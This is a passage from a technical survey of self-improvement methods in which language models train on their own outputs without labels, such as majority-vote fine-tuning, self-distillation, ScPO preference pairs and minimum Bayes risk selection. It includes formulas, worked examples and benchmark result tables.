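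In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) reran LMSI with majority labels on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a much stronger small model. They trained and tested it on the same 83 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. Single-sample accuracy rose only from 66.0% to 66.5%, although the untrained model's majority vote scored 83.1%.

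Unlike the original, this rerun required the majority answer to receive at least 50% of the votes. That left 56 problems and 1,661 chains, or about 30 agreeing chains out of 32 per problem, so the model had little to learn from them. Training was also far shorter than PaLM's, with only one pass through the data. Three passes, each with new samples, raised accuracy to 68.3%.

### Training on the outputs that disagree

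LMSI discards every chain that misses the majority answer, whereas Unsupervised On-Policy Self-Distillation (U-OPSD), from *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trains on exactly those chains.

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for the next token, which give it more information than a single target token would. "On-policy" means the student trains on text it generated itself, including its mistakes. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. Earlier versions of the method gave the teacher the correct solution, while U-OPSD gives it one of the model's own solutions that reached the majority answer.

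The method works as follows:

1. Sample eight rollouts for a question and find the majority answer. Skip the question if that answer has less than half the votes, or if no rollout gives a different answer.
2. Show the teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, the longest rollout that agrees with the majority.
3. Go through a disagreeing rollout token by token. At each position, compute the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token, given the rollout up to that point.
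4. Update the student so that its probabilities move toward the teacher's.

For a question *x*, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}^-|}\sum_{y^-\in\mathcal{B}^-}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,\,y^+,\,y^-_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y^-_{<t})\Big).$$

Here *y*⁺ is the agreeing rollout given to the teacher, 𝓑⁻ is the set of disagreeing rollouts *y*⁻ used for training, and *y*⁻ with subscript < *t* is the part of a rollout before token *t*. The teacher is *π*₀ and the student is *π* with subscript *θ*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities match, and it grows when the student assigns low probability to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability.

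In the restaurant problem, the teacher is given a solution that ends in $108. It then assigns probabilities to the tokens of a chain that ends in $96, which adds up the entrees and calculates the tip without including the appetizer. Just before the mistake, the teacher should give a higher probability than the student to adding the $10, and training moves the student's probability toward the teacher's. Where their probabilities are already similar, training changes almost nothing. Reinforcement learning would typically lower the probability of every token in that chain, including the correct multiplication of four entrees by $20.

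A wrong majority can do direct harm here. If $96 were correct, the teacher would steer the two correct chains toward the wrong answer, $108. When Li and colleagues checked 64 of their training problems, 94.0% passed the vote threshold, and 86.7% of the resulting labels were correct.

They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems without answers. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with reasoning mode off and on. The last row is for the version of self-distillation that shows the teacher the correct solution.

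| Method | 4B, off | 8B, off | 4B, on | 8B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.0% | 43.6% | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| TTRL | 41.8% | 43.5% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| U-OPSD | 49.5% | 54.3% | 77.1% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation with correct solutions | 46.3% | 52.0% | 76.2% | 78.0% |

U-OPSD gained 8.5 and 10.7 points with the reasoning mode off, beating the version that used correct solutions, and about two points with it on. The figures for both kinds of self-distillation are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues tested each model at six stages of training and reported the best score, and a user without an answer key could not tell which stage was best. Li and colleagues also had not yet repeated the training runs to measure how much the results vary.

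Their other experiments suggest that the reasoning is more useful than the label, as it was for LMSI. When the teacher saw only the majority answer without the solution, the 8B model ended up less accurate than before training. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the divergence used as the loss made the model repeat phrases until it reached the length limit, and the share of rollouts with a readable final answer fell from 99% to 33%.

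A strict vote threshold removed most of the benefit. In a separate set of runs on the 8B model, accuracy was 58.6% with a threshold of 0.3, 57.1% with 0.5 and 44.4% with 0.9. With eight rollouts, a threshold of 0.9 requires all eight answers to agree, which leaves no disagreeing rollout to train on.

### When the majority helps the teacher

Gkountouras and colleagues independently developed a similar method, CANON, which trains on all the rollouts instead of only the disagreeing ones. On the 83 AMC problems, it raised single-sample accuracy from 66.0% to 76.5%, close to the 76.9% they got by showing the teacher verified solutions. Leaving out the disagreeing rollouts lowered accuracy to 73.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions given to CANON's teacher reached only 67.4%, so most of the advantage over LMSI comes from matching the teacher's probabilities instead of copying text. One likely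 reason is that a model already gives high probability to text it has written, so training it to copy that text changes it little.

They also examined how the gain depended on the untrained model's majority answer, pooling results from three models on several tests:

| Majority answer before training | Cases | Change in single-sample accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with under 50% of the votes | 239 | +21.5 points |
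| Correct, with 50% or more | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong, with under 50% | 338 | +2.6 points |
| Wrong, with 50% or more | 41 | −3.0 points |

The largest gains came on questions that a 50% threshold would discard. Adding that threshold to CANON lowered its AMC result from 76.5% to 72.1%. Popular wrong answers reduced accuracy, but they were rare in this sample. They would lower accuracy more where they are common, as Ding found on GPQA Diamond.

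Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, use the disagreeing rollouts more cautiously. In their method, CoDA, the teacher guides the student on a fresh rollout. A penalty discourages the student from becoming more likely than the starting model to write the disagreeing rollouts. They keep this penalty small because a disagreeing rollout may be correct. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on five competition tests rose from 52.0% to 53.7% without the penalty and to 54.6% with it.

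Guo and colleagues also tracked accuracy on one of the five tests during training. Without the penalty, accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply, while with the penalty it declined more gradually. When they used an answer key to remove the questions with wrong majority answers, accuracy remained stable, which suggests that the wrong majorities caused the decline.

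## Preference pairs built from vote counts: ScPO

CoDA only discourages the model from making the disagreeing rollouts more likely. ScPO, which Prasad and colleagues introduced two years earlier, trains the model against one such rollout by using it as the rejected output in a direct preference optimisation (DPO) pair.

### The DPO loss

DPO comes from reinforcement learning on human preferences, where a model should earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of its starting point. A number *β* sets the price of moving away. For any reward *r*, the model *π* that strikes the best balance gives each output *y* a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(*r*/*β*). Solving for the reward gives

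$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities for question *x* add up to one.

Rafailov and colleagues combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption that people prefer output *y*⁺ to output *y*⁻ with probability *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)). The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Both outputs answer the same question, so the *Z* terms cancel, and the loss for one pair needs no separate reward model:

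$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Before training, the model equals the reference, both ratios are 1, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose *β* is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one. The number inside *σ* becomes 0.5 × log 4 = 0.69, *σ* rises to two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.41. The pair's weight in the next update also falls, from one half to one third.

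The loss would be the same 0.41 if the preferred output became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The DPO loss can therefore fall even as the preferred output becomes less likely. ScPO adds a second term that directly raises the preferred output's probability.

### From votes to pairs

One round of ScPO on mathematics problems works like this:

1. Sample eight outputs per question at temperature 0.7 and count the votes for each final answer.
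2. Skip the question if the top answer has fewer votes than a threshold, usually half.
3. Pick at random one output that reached the top answer and one that reached the rarest answer.
4. Train on these pairs, using the model from the start of the round as the reference.

The loss multiplies both terms by a weight *w*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}}=w\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\right],\qquad w=\frac{V(y^+)-V(y^-)}{k}.$$

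Here *V* counts the votes for an output's answer, *k* is the number of samples, |*y*⁺| is the preferred output's length in tokens, and *α* weights the second term. Prasad and colleagues used *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5.

In the restaurant problem, $108 has five votes, above the threshold of four. Its pair with $100 has a weight of 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5, as before. The weight would be 0.75 for a seven-to-one split and zero for a four-to-four split.

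If all eight samples for a question agree, ScPO has no answer to reject and cannot form a preference pair, whereas LMSI takes the most training examples from these questions. To find a disagreeing output for them, Prasad and colleagues drew eight more samples at temperature 1.2. They also had Llama-3 8B Instruct write new problems modelled on four real ones, and removed those for which no answer reached the vote threshold.

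### When the rejected answer is correct

LMSI trains on the most popular answer as if it were right. ScPO also trains against the rarest answer as if it were wrong, which can be a mistake only when the most popular answer is wrong, since the two answers can't both be correct. If $100 were the correct answer to the restaurant problem, ScPO would make the only correct solution less likely and a wrong one more likely. On a question with two possible answers, this happens whenever the majority is wrong. With many possible answers, the rejected output is more often wrong too, as it would be if $96 were correct.

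The risk is greatest on hard questions, where the correct answer may be present but outvoted, as Yu and colleagues found on many problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the correct answer survives early in training as a competitive minority and then disappears. Its remedy reverses ScPO's rule by giving a small positive reward to minority answers that appear often enough. *What If Consensus Lies?* penalises a rare answer only if the model's uncertainty while generating it was also at least average.

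Wang and colleagues worked out what mislabelled pairs cost when there are two possible answers. With high probability, a model trained on *N* pairs satisfies

$$R\le\widetilde{R}+\mathbb{E}[U]+G_N.$$

*R* is the model's average loss against the true preferences, and *R* with a tilde is its average loss on the vote-based pairs. Losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *U* is the chance of a wrong majority label. *G* covers sampling error and shrinks as *N* grows, but adding more questions of the same kind does not reduce the average of *U* in the bound.

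### ScPO against LMSI and the answer key

Prasad and colleagues ran four methods on Llama-3 8B for two rounds each. All four learn from the model's own outputs. Unlike the original, their LMSI baseline filters all questions by vote share. The third method builds DPO pairs from the scores of a separate reward model, ArmoRM. The fourth uses the answer key to pair a correct output with a wrong one. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding:

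| Training signal | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 48.7% | 50.1% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| LMSI | 53.5% | 56.7% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| ScPO | 61.0% | 63.9% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| Answer key | 61.4% | 64.3% | 18.6% | 20.3% |

Over two rounds, ScPO improved on the untrained model's 41.2% on GSM8K by 22.7 points and its 14.5% on MATH by 5.3 points. The first round produced 19.9 points of the GSM8K gain. ScPO finished ahead of LMSI by 7.2 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH, and behind training with the answer key by only 0.4 and 0.6 points.

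Most of ScPO's lead over LMSI comes from training with a rejected output. When Prasad and colleagues set every weight to 1, the model still reached 62.6% on GSM8K and 18.7% on MATH after two rounds. The weighting therefore explains about 1.3 points of the 7.2-point lead on GSM8K and 1.0 of the 2.8-point lead on MATH. But when the models voted over eight answers, the unweighted one was a point better than the weighted one on MATH after two rounds.

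The near-tie with the answer key compares runs trained on different questions. The answer-key run used only questions from the training sets, whereas ScPO added thousands that Llama had generated. Combining the answer key with the new questions raised accuracy to 66.6% on GSM8K and 20.5% on MATH. The model trained with the answer key also had a larger lead under majority voting, scoring 72.6% against 71.1% on GSM8K and 26.9% against 24.6% on MATH. Correct labels can change which answer the model gives most often, and this is easier to see in a vote than in a single output.

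Results on Llama-3.1 8B were similar. ScPO reached 64.2% on GSM8K and 23.2% on MATH, compared with 65.5% and 22.9% for training with the answer key. LMSI reached 52.4% on GSM8K and 15.9% on MATH, barely above the starting model's 15.7% on MATH.

ArmoRM did worse than voting on GSM8K even though its training data included GSM8K and MATH problems. It also ranked a wrong output above a correct one more often than voting did. Voting produced more ties, but ScPO gives ties zero weight, so they do no harm.

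Prasad and colleagues also tested ScPO on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles that ask the solver to work out from clues who lives in which house and what each person owns or likes. Each answer is a whole table, so sampled answers rarely match exactly, and the researchers lowered the threshold to two votes out of 16 for the first round. Llama-3 8B Instruct solved 11.6% of the puzzles before training and 18.1% after two rounds of ScPO, slightly more than the much larger Llama-3 70B, which solved 17.2%. After one round of training on the reward model's pairs instead, the 8B model solved 11.3%.

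LMSI reached 16.8% on ZebraLogic, only 13 puzzles fewer than ScPO, so the evidence there for preference pairs over plain fine-tuning is weak. ZebraLogic has no training set, and both methods trained on the test puzzles, without solutions, and on rewritten versions of them. The scores therefore show how well the model learned to solve those puzzles, but are little evidence of how well it would solve new ones.

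### How many votes to require

Prasad and colleagues varied the threshold for the first round on MATH and used the answer key to check the resulting pairs. Pair quality in the table is the accuracy of the preferred outputs minus the accuracy of the rejected ones.

| Votes needed, out of 8 | Pairs | Pair quality | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 3 | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
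| 4 | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 6 | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

Pair quality rises up to the strictest threshold, but test accuracy peaks at half the votes. At six votes, the model is barely better than before training. At four votes, a quality of 57 points means that at least 57% of the pairs rank a correct output above a wrong one, and at most about 22% reverse that order. ScPO can evidently learn from a set of pairs that contains many errors.

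Prasad and colleagues suspect that 700 pairs are too few and too uniform for a model of this size. The strictest threshold also keeps the easiest questions, from which the model learns the least. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it did not hold the number of pairs fixed.

"Self-Consistency Preference Optimization" argues that ScPO comes close to the answer-key results because vote share correlates strongly with accuracy. The correlation, measured by Somers' D (which runs from −1 to 1), was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.39 with two samples per question to 0.89 with 16.

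These figures compare the most popular answers with the least popular ones, which is the comparison a preference pair requires. They do not measure how well vote share separates correct majority answers from incorrect ones. Ding's correlations, which used only majority answers, were much lower, but they came from different models and tests and used a different measure.

### Later rounds and the labelled development set

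ScPO's second training round improved single-answer accuracy but not voted accuracy. With eight votes per question, voted accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH. The gap between single-answer and voted accuracy shrank from 10.5 to 7.2 points on GSM8K and from 8.3 to 4.9 on MATH. The share of votes for the top answer rose with each round. A third round added less than half a point to single-answer accuracy on either test, as expected when the labels are no longer improving and the model's answers already match most of them. On Llama-3.1, however, the second round did raise voted accuracy, by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on MATH.

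ScPO's training pairs contain no human answers, but its settings depend on them. Prasad and colleagues set aside about 800 labelled problems from each of the GSM8K and MATH training sets to choose the vote threshold and the best of ten passes through the data in each round. ZebraLogic has no such set, so they reused the number of passes that had worked best on MATH.

The threshold table shows how much this help can matter. Choosing six votes instead of four would have lost 2.6 of the 2.9 points gained in that round, and a user who judged the pairs by agreement alone would have had reason to choose six.

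### Voting on what programs output

Votes on final answers don't work for code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, voted on the programs' behaviour instead. A language model writes about ten test inputs for each problem. The model in training writes ten programs, a computer runs them all on every input, and the most common output for each input becomes the expected one. A program's score is the share of these tests it passes:

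$$s(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(y(i_j)=\hat{o}_j\big),$$

where *y*(*i*ⱼ) is what program *y* returns for input *i*ⱼ, *ô*ⱼ is the most common output for that input, and *n* is the number of tests.

Suppose a model writes four programs to return the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list. Two are correct. The third starts its search for the maximum at zero, so it fails when all the numbers are negative. The fourth subtracts the first number from the last.

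| Input | Two correct programs | Maximum starts at 0 | Last minus first | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9, 2 | 7 | 7 | −7 | 7 |
| −2, −6 | 4 | 6 | −4 | 4 |
| Tests passed | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | |

In each pair, the preferred program must pass at least half the tests, and the rejected one must pass clearly fewer. With a required margin of 0.4, one of the settings Jiao and colleagues used, each correct program is paired with the fourth. The third program is too close to the others to be in any pair. The margin makes it less likely that one wrong expected output determines which program is preferred.

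They tested the method on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, which they had first fine-tuned on programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt in two programming tests, after one round of preference training on the same set of problems.

| Source of the tests | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests supplied with the problems | 16.9% | 22.9% |
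| Outputs voted by the model's own programs | 17.4% | 23.4% |
| The same, cut to the number supplied | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Outputs voted by GPT-4o's programs | 17.9% | 24.0% |

Training on the model's own tests scored half a point higher than training on the supplied ones, although only 62.7% of the expected outputs in the model's tests matched those of a reference program. There were about ten of the model's tests per problem, compared with five supplied ones. When the numbers were made equal, training on the model's tests left it worse than before. These results support using many imperfect tests where correct ones are scarce, but they give no reason to think that voted outputs are as good as true ones.

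Stronger models and human labels also played a larger role here than in ScPO. GPT-4o wrote the programs for the initial fine-tuning, and those that failed the true tests were removed. GPT-4o or Mistral Large wrote the test inputs, and labelled problems were used for validation.

For mathematics, the method reduces to a vote on the final answer. Jiao and colleagues ran it for longer than Prasad and colleagues did. Llama-3.1 8B, which had already been trained on GPT-4o's solutions and labels, improved on MATH from 55.0% to 57.8% over five rounds, each with about 160,000 new questions. Mathstral 7B, which saw the same questions in every round, rose from 66.7% to 68.6% in two rounds and fell to 68.2% in the third. Jiao and colleagues attribute the plateau to a shortage of useful questions. As the model improves, more questions become too easy to produce a rejected output, while the hardest still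 produce no correct output to prefer.

### Pairs from debates and from similarity

More recent methods change where the votes come from. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, let three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Outputs that agree with the final majority become preferred, the others become rejected, and DPO trains on the pairs. They compared this with a simplified ScPO, which used the votes from before the debate and left out the weighting. The table shows the change in single-answer accuracy, in points, averaged over three runs:

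| Model | MATH, plain votes | MATH, debate | GSM8K, plain votes | GSM8K, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | +2.3 | +16.7 | +15.9 | +23.8 |
| Llama 3B | +3.4 | +12.5 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| Phi 4B | +0.1 | +6.9 | +5.9 | +7.3 |
| Llama 8B | +3.7 | +17.1 | +12.9 | +18.2 |

Training on plain vote pairs improved results in every case, though only slightly on MATH. Reinforcement learning on the same early votes was less consistent. It raised Qwen 2B's GSM8K score by 24.5 points but lowered Llama 3B's by 22.3 and Llama 8B's by 13.5.

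The comparison puts ScPO at a disadvantage, because three votes make a poor label. Before training, the three Qwen copies all gave different answers on 45.6% of GSM8K questions. Samanta and colleagues also limited outputs to 256 tokens. Some of the improvement came from models learning to finish within that limit, although the researchers report that gains persisted without it.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) uses vote-based pairs to train a judge, a model that picks the better of two answers to a question about an image. The judge writes several assessments of each pair, and training keeps only those that favour the answer that won the vote.

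Jiang and colleagues extended the pairs to translations and summaries. They prefer the output with the highest average similarity in meaning to the others and reject the one with the lowest. Because a few stray outputs can distort these averages, they first group similar outputs and keep only the largest group. The rejected output is therefore the least typical member of that group, whereas ScPO rejects the rarest answer overall.

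## Scoring outputs when there is no short answer to count: minimum Bayes risk

Two good summaries of the same article rarely match word for word, so counting identical outputs would give each summary one vote. Jiang and colleagues instead use average similarity, which is a form of minimum Bayes risk (MBR). This rule comes from statistical decision theory, and researchers in speech recognition and machine translation have used it since the 1990s. SEALONG also uses MBR to choose training data for questions about long documents.

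### From counting votes to averaging similarity

MBR needs a utility, a function *u*(*y*, *y*′) that measures how good output *y* would be if *y*′ were the right one. The utility can be exact match, word overlap or the closeness of two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The score of *y* is its expected utility over the model's own outputs, and a program estimates it from *N* samples:

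$$S(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[u(y,y')\big]\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(y,y_j).$$

The program then picks the sample with the highest score. "Risk" in the name means expected loss, and minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility.

Ideally, MBR would average over the distribution of outputs people would write. Nobody knows that distribution, so MBR uses the model's own instead, as *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) explains. A high score therefore shows only that an output is typical of the model.

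Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, showed that self-consistency is a special case of MBR. Let *a*(*y*) be the final answer of output *y*, and let the utility be 1 when two final answers are equal and 0 otherwise. The score is then

$$S(y_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(a(y_i)=a(y_j)\big)=\frac{V(y_i)}{N},$$

where *V* counts the votes for the output's answer. This is the vote share, so the highest score goes to the majority answer. In the restaurant problem, the five chains that end in $108 score 5/8 each, and they tie because the utility ignores the reasoning.

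*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) proves that the risk of the majority answer is one minus its vote share. This risk is computed from the model's own answers, so it can be low even when the majority answer is wrong.

### Embeddings and the centre of the samples

Suppose the utility is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. If *e*ᵢ is the embedding of output *i*, scaled to length 1, the similarity of two outputs is the inner product *e*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The sum can move inside the product:

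$$S(y_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e_i\cdot e_j=e_i\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e_j\Big)=e_i\cdot\bar e.$$

The vector *ē* is the average embedding, or the centre of the samples, so the rule picks the output most closely aligned with the centre. That output is also the nearest to the centre, because

$$\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2=1+\lVert\bar e\rVert^2-2\,S(y_i).$$

Jiang and colleagues leave out each output's similarity to itself. Since that similarity is always 1, the ranking stays the same.

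With 64 outputs, the shortcut takes 64 comparisons with the centre instead of 2,016 between pairs. But if the samples form two groups with different meanings, the centre lies between them, and an output that mixes the two can score highest. Keeping only the largest group before scoring, as Jiang and colleagues do, reduces this risk.

### Four outputs scored by hand

The similarities in the next two tables are invented for illustration. The first question is why a bridge opened late.

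| Output | With 1 | With 2 | With 3 | With 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "A flood destroyed one of the piers." | – | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 2. "The builders lost a pier in a flood." | 0.90 | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3. "The river flooded." | 0.70 | 0.60 | – | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4. "The money ran out." | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.27 |

An exact-match vote would be a four-way tie. MBR picks the first output, and a preference pair would set it against the fourth.

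The second question is when the bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1932.

| Output | With 1 | With 2 | With 3 | With 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1932, two years late." | – | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.760 |
| 2. "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1923, two years late." | 0.98 | – | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.763 |
| 3. "It opened in 1932 after long delays." | 0.70 | 0.71 | – | 0.65 | 0.687 |
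| 4. "1932." | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | – | 0.617 |

A vote on the year would choose 1932 by three to one. MBR picks the only wrong output, because the first two outputs are almost identical in wording and the wrong one scores higher through a difference of 0.01 in one similarity. A preference pair would then train the model to prefer the wrong answer to "1932." Grouping similar outputs first wouldn't help, since the wrong output would be grouped with a correct one.

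Real utilities have the same weakness. Bertsch and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Amrhein and Sennrich that MBR with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, produced more errors in numbers and names because COMET is not sensitive enough to them.

### Translation models trained on their own translations

MBR takes a lot of compute when a model has to write and compare many outputs for every request. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues, 2023) moved that computation into training, much as LMSI does for majority voting. A 375-million-parameter English–German model wrote 256 translations of each sentence. BLEURT, a learned metric that rates a translation against a reference, scored each translation using the others as references. The translation with the highest average score became the target for supervised fine-tuning. The scoring took 7.65 minutes per sentence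 on a specialised AI chip.

After training, the model translated with beam search, which extends several likely partial translations at once and returns the most probable result. The table shows scores on COMET20, a version of COMET.

| Model | COMET20 |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.79 |
| Before fine-tuning, with MBR for every test sentence | 59.35 |
| Fine-tuned on its own beam-search translations | 57.08 |
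| Fine-tuned on its own MBR choices, 30,000 sentences | 58.02 |
| Fine-tuned on its own MBR choices, 200,000 sentences | 59.94 |
| Fine-tuned on human translations, 30,000 sentences | 60.95 |
| Fine-tuned on MBR choices from the larger PaLM-2, 200,000 sentences | 63.51 |

Training the model on its own MBR choices for 200,000 sentences raised its score by 2.15 points, slightly more than using MBR at test time did. The gain from training on 30,000 sentences was not statistically significant. Training on beam-search translations made the model worse, so the benefit came from selecting translations by MBR. Training on outputs from PaLM-2, which had learned from human translations, helped more than twice as much as training on the model's own outputs.

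Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, turned the same kind of ranking into preference pairs. They sampled 8 to 32 translations per sentence from BLOOMZ, a 7.1-billion-parameter multilingual model, and from a version of it tuned for translation. BLEURT was again the utility. In their main setting, they paired the best translation with the middle one and the middle one with the worst, then trained on these pairs with DPO.

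On Chinese–English news, the translation version's scores rose from 60.3 to 63.9 on BLEURT and from 77.0 to 78.7 on COMET. MBR over 32 samples from the untrained model had given 63.4 and 78.3. Pairing neighbours in the ranking worked much less well. With 32 translations per sentence, it raised plain BLOOMZ's BLEURT score only from 59.6 to 60.4, while the wider pairs raised it to at least 63.6. Neighbours differ little in quality, so small scoring errors can easily reverse their order.

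DPO training on MBR pairs can also make a model worse when MBR itself improves the model's outputs only slightly. Yang and colleagues started another run from a model already fine-tuned on human French–English translations. MBR over 32 samples raised that model's COMET score only from 86.6 to 86.9, and DPO on the MBR pairs lowered it to 83.4.

### A judge model as the utility

Open-ended requests, such as those for advice or a short story, allow much more varied answers than translation does. For these, *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) uses Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for grading. Prometheus reads the request, a candidate answer and a second answer that serves as the reference, then scores the candidate from 1 to 5. The candidate's MBR score is the average of its scores with each of the other answers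 as the reference.

Wu and colleagues first compared utilities without training, using 30 answers per request from five Llama models. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4o compares each answer with one from GPT-4.

| How the answer was chosen | Change in win rate |
|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 points |
| Prometheus grading each answer without a reference | +1.7 points |
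| MBR with BERTScore (similarity of individual tokens in context) | +1.5 points |
| MBR with ROUGE (shared words) | +1.3 points |
| MBR with embeddings of the whole answer | −1.4 points |

The same judge was about twice as useful when it had other answers to compare with, even though these came from the model and could be wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reference makes grading easier and that averaging evens out the judge's individual mistakes. They think whole-answer embeddings failed because such embeddings capture the general topic but miss finer differences between answers.

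Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and 13B on 3,000 example conversations. They then ran three rounds of DPO, each with 3,000 new requests and 12 answers per request, training the model to prefer the answer with the highest MBR score over the one with the lowest. The 7B model's win rate rose from 5.2% to 8.9%, just under the 10.0% it had reached using MBR without this training. The 13B model's win rate rose from 8.2% to 15.3%, above the corresponding MBR result of 13.6%.

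Supervised fine-tuning on the top answers helped much less, raising the 7B model's win rate to 6.8% after two rounds before a third round lowered it to 6.5%. As with ScPO and LMSI, most of the benefit depended on having a rejected output. The gains were generally larger for writing than for mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the training requests, which were mostly about writing.

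### What comes from outside the model

In these experiments, the model writes the outputs, but the utility function comes from outside it. BLEURT and COMET are metrics trained on human ratings of translations, so human judgement shapes the labels even when nobody has translated the training sentences. GPT-3.5 wrote the 3,000 conversations that Wu and colleagues started from.

A learned metric of this kind is close to a reward model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on hard translation comparisons from a reward-model benchmark. CometKiwi beat the two leading models on Chinese and roughly matched them on German. MBR training with BLEURT therefore has more in common with the ArmoRM baseline in the ScPO experiments than with a plain vote. Exact match and ROUGE are fixed rules that are not learned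 from quality ratings. An embedding model is also an outside model, but it is trained on similarity of meaning, not quality.

BLEURT and COMET20 were trained on the same human judgements, so COMET20 is not an independent check on a model trained with BLEURT. To offset this, Finkelstein and colleagues also reported MetricX-23, on which scores closer to zero are better. Training on 200,000 sentences improved the score only from −0.73 to −0.69, and training on 30,000 worsened it to −0.75. Nine professional translators found fewer errors in a model's output after it was trained with a related method, which rates each translation directly without comparing it with others. They did not assess the models trained with MBR.

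The outputs used for comparison can also come from other models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own solutions, keeping only those whose answers matched a chosen target. On MATH-500, accuracy rose by 1.5 points when the target was the model's own majority answer, 4.5 when it was the consensus of other models, and 5.5 when it was the true answer. Each figure comes from a single training run, but this order would be expected if the other models share only some of the first model's mistakes.

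### Semantic Voting against self-judging

Semantic Voting, which Jiang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, scores outputs with a small embedding model called SimCSE, without human quality ratings or a judge. They sampled 64 outputs per input, used the scores to build pairs, and trained on the pairs with DPO. They compared this with two methods that build pairs from the model's own assessment of its outputs. Self-judging follows the setup in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and the confidence method prefers the outputs that the model generated with the least uncertainty.

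The table averages their BLEU scores for translation into English from German, French, Russian and Spanish. BLEU counts short runs of words shared with a human translation.

| Model | Untrained | Self-judging | Confidence | Semantic Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.1 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 18.2 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.9 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama 1B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
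| Llama 3B | 7.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 8B | 21.9 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

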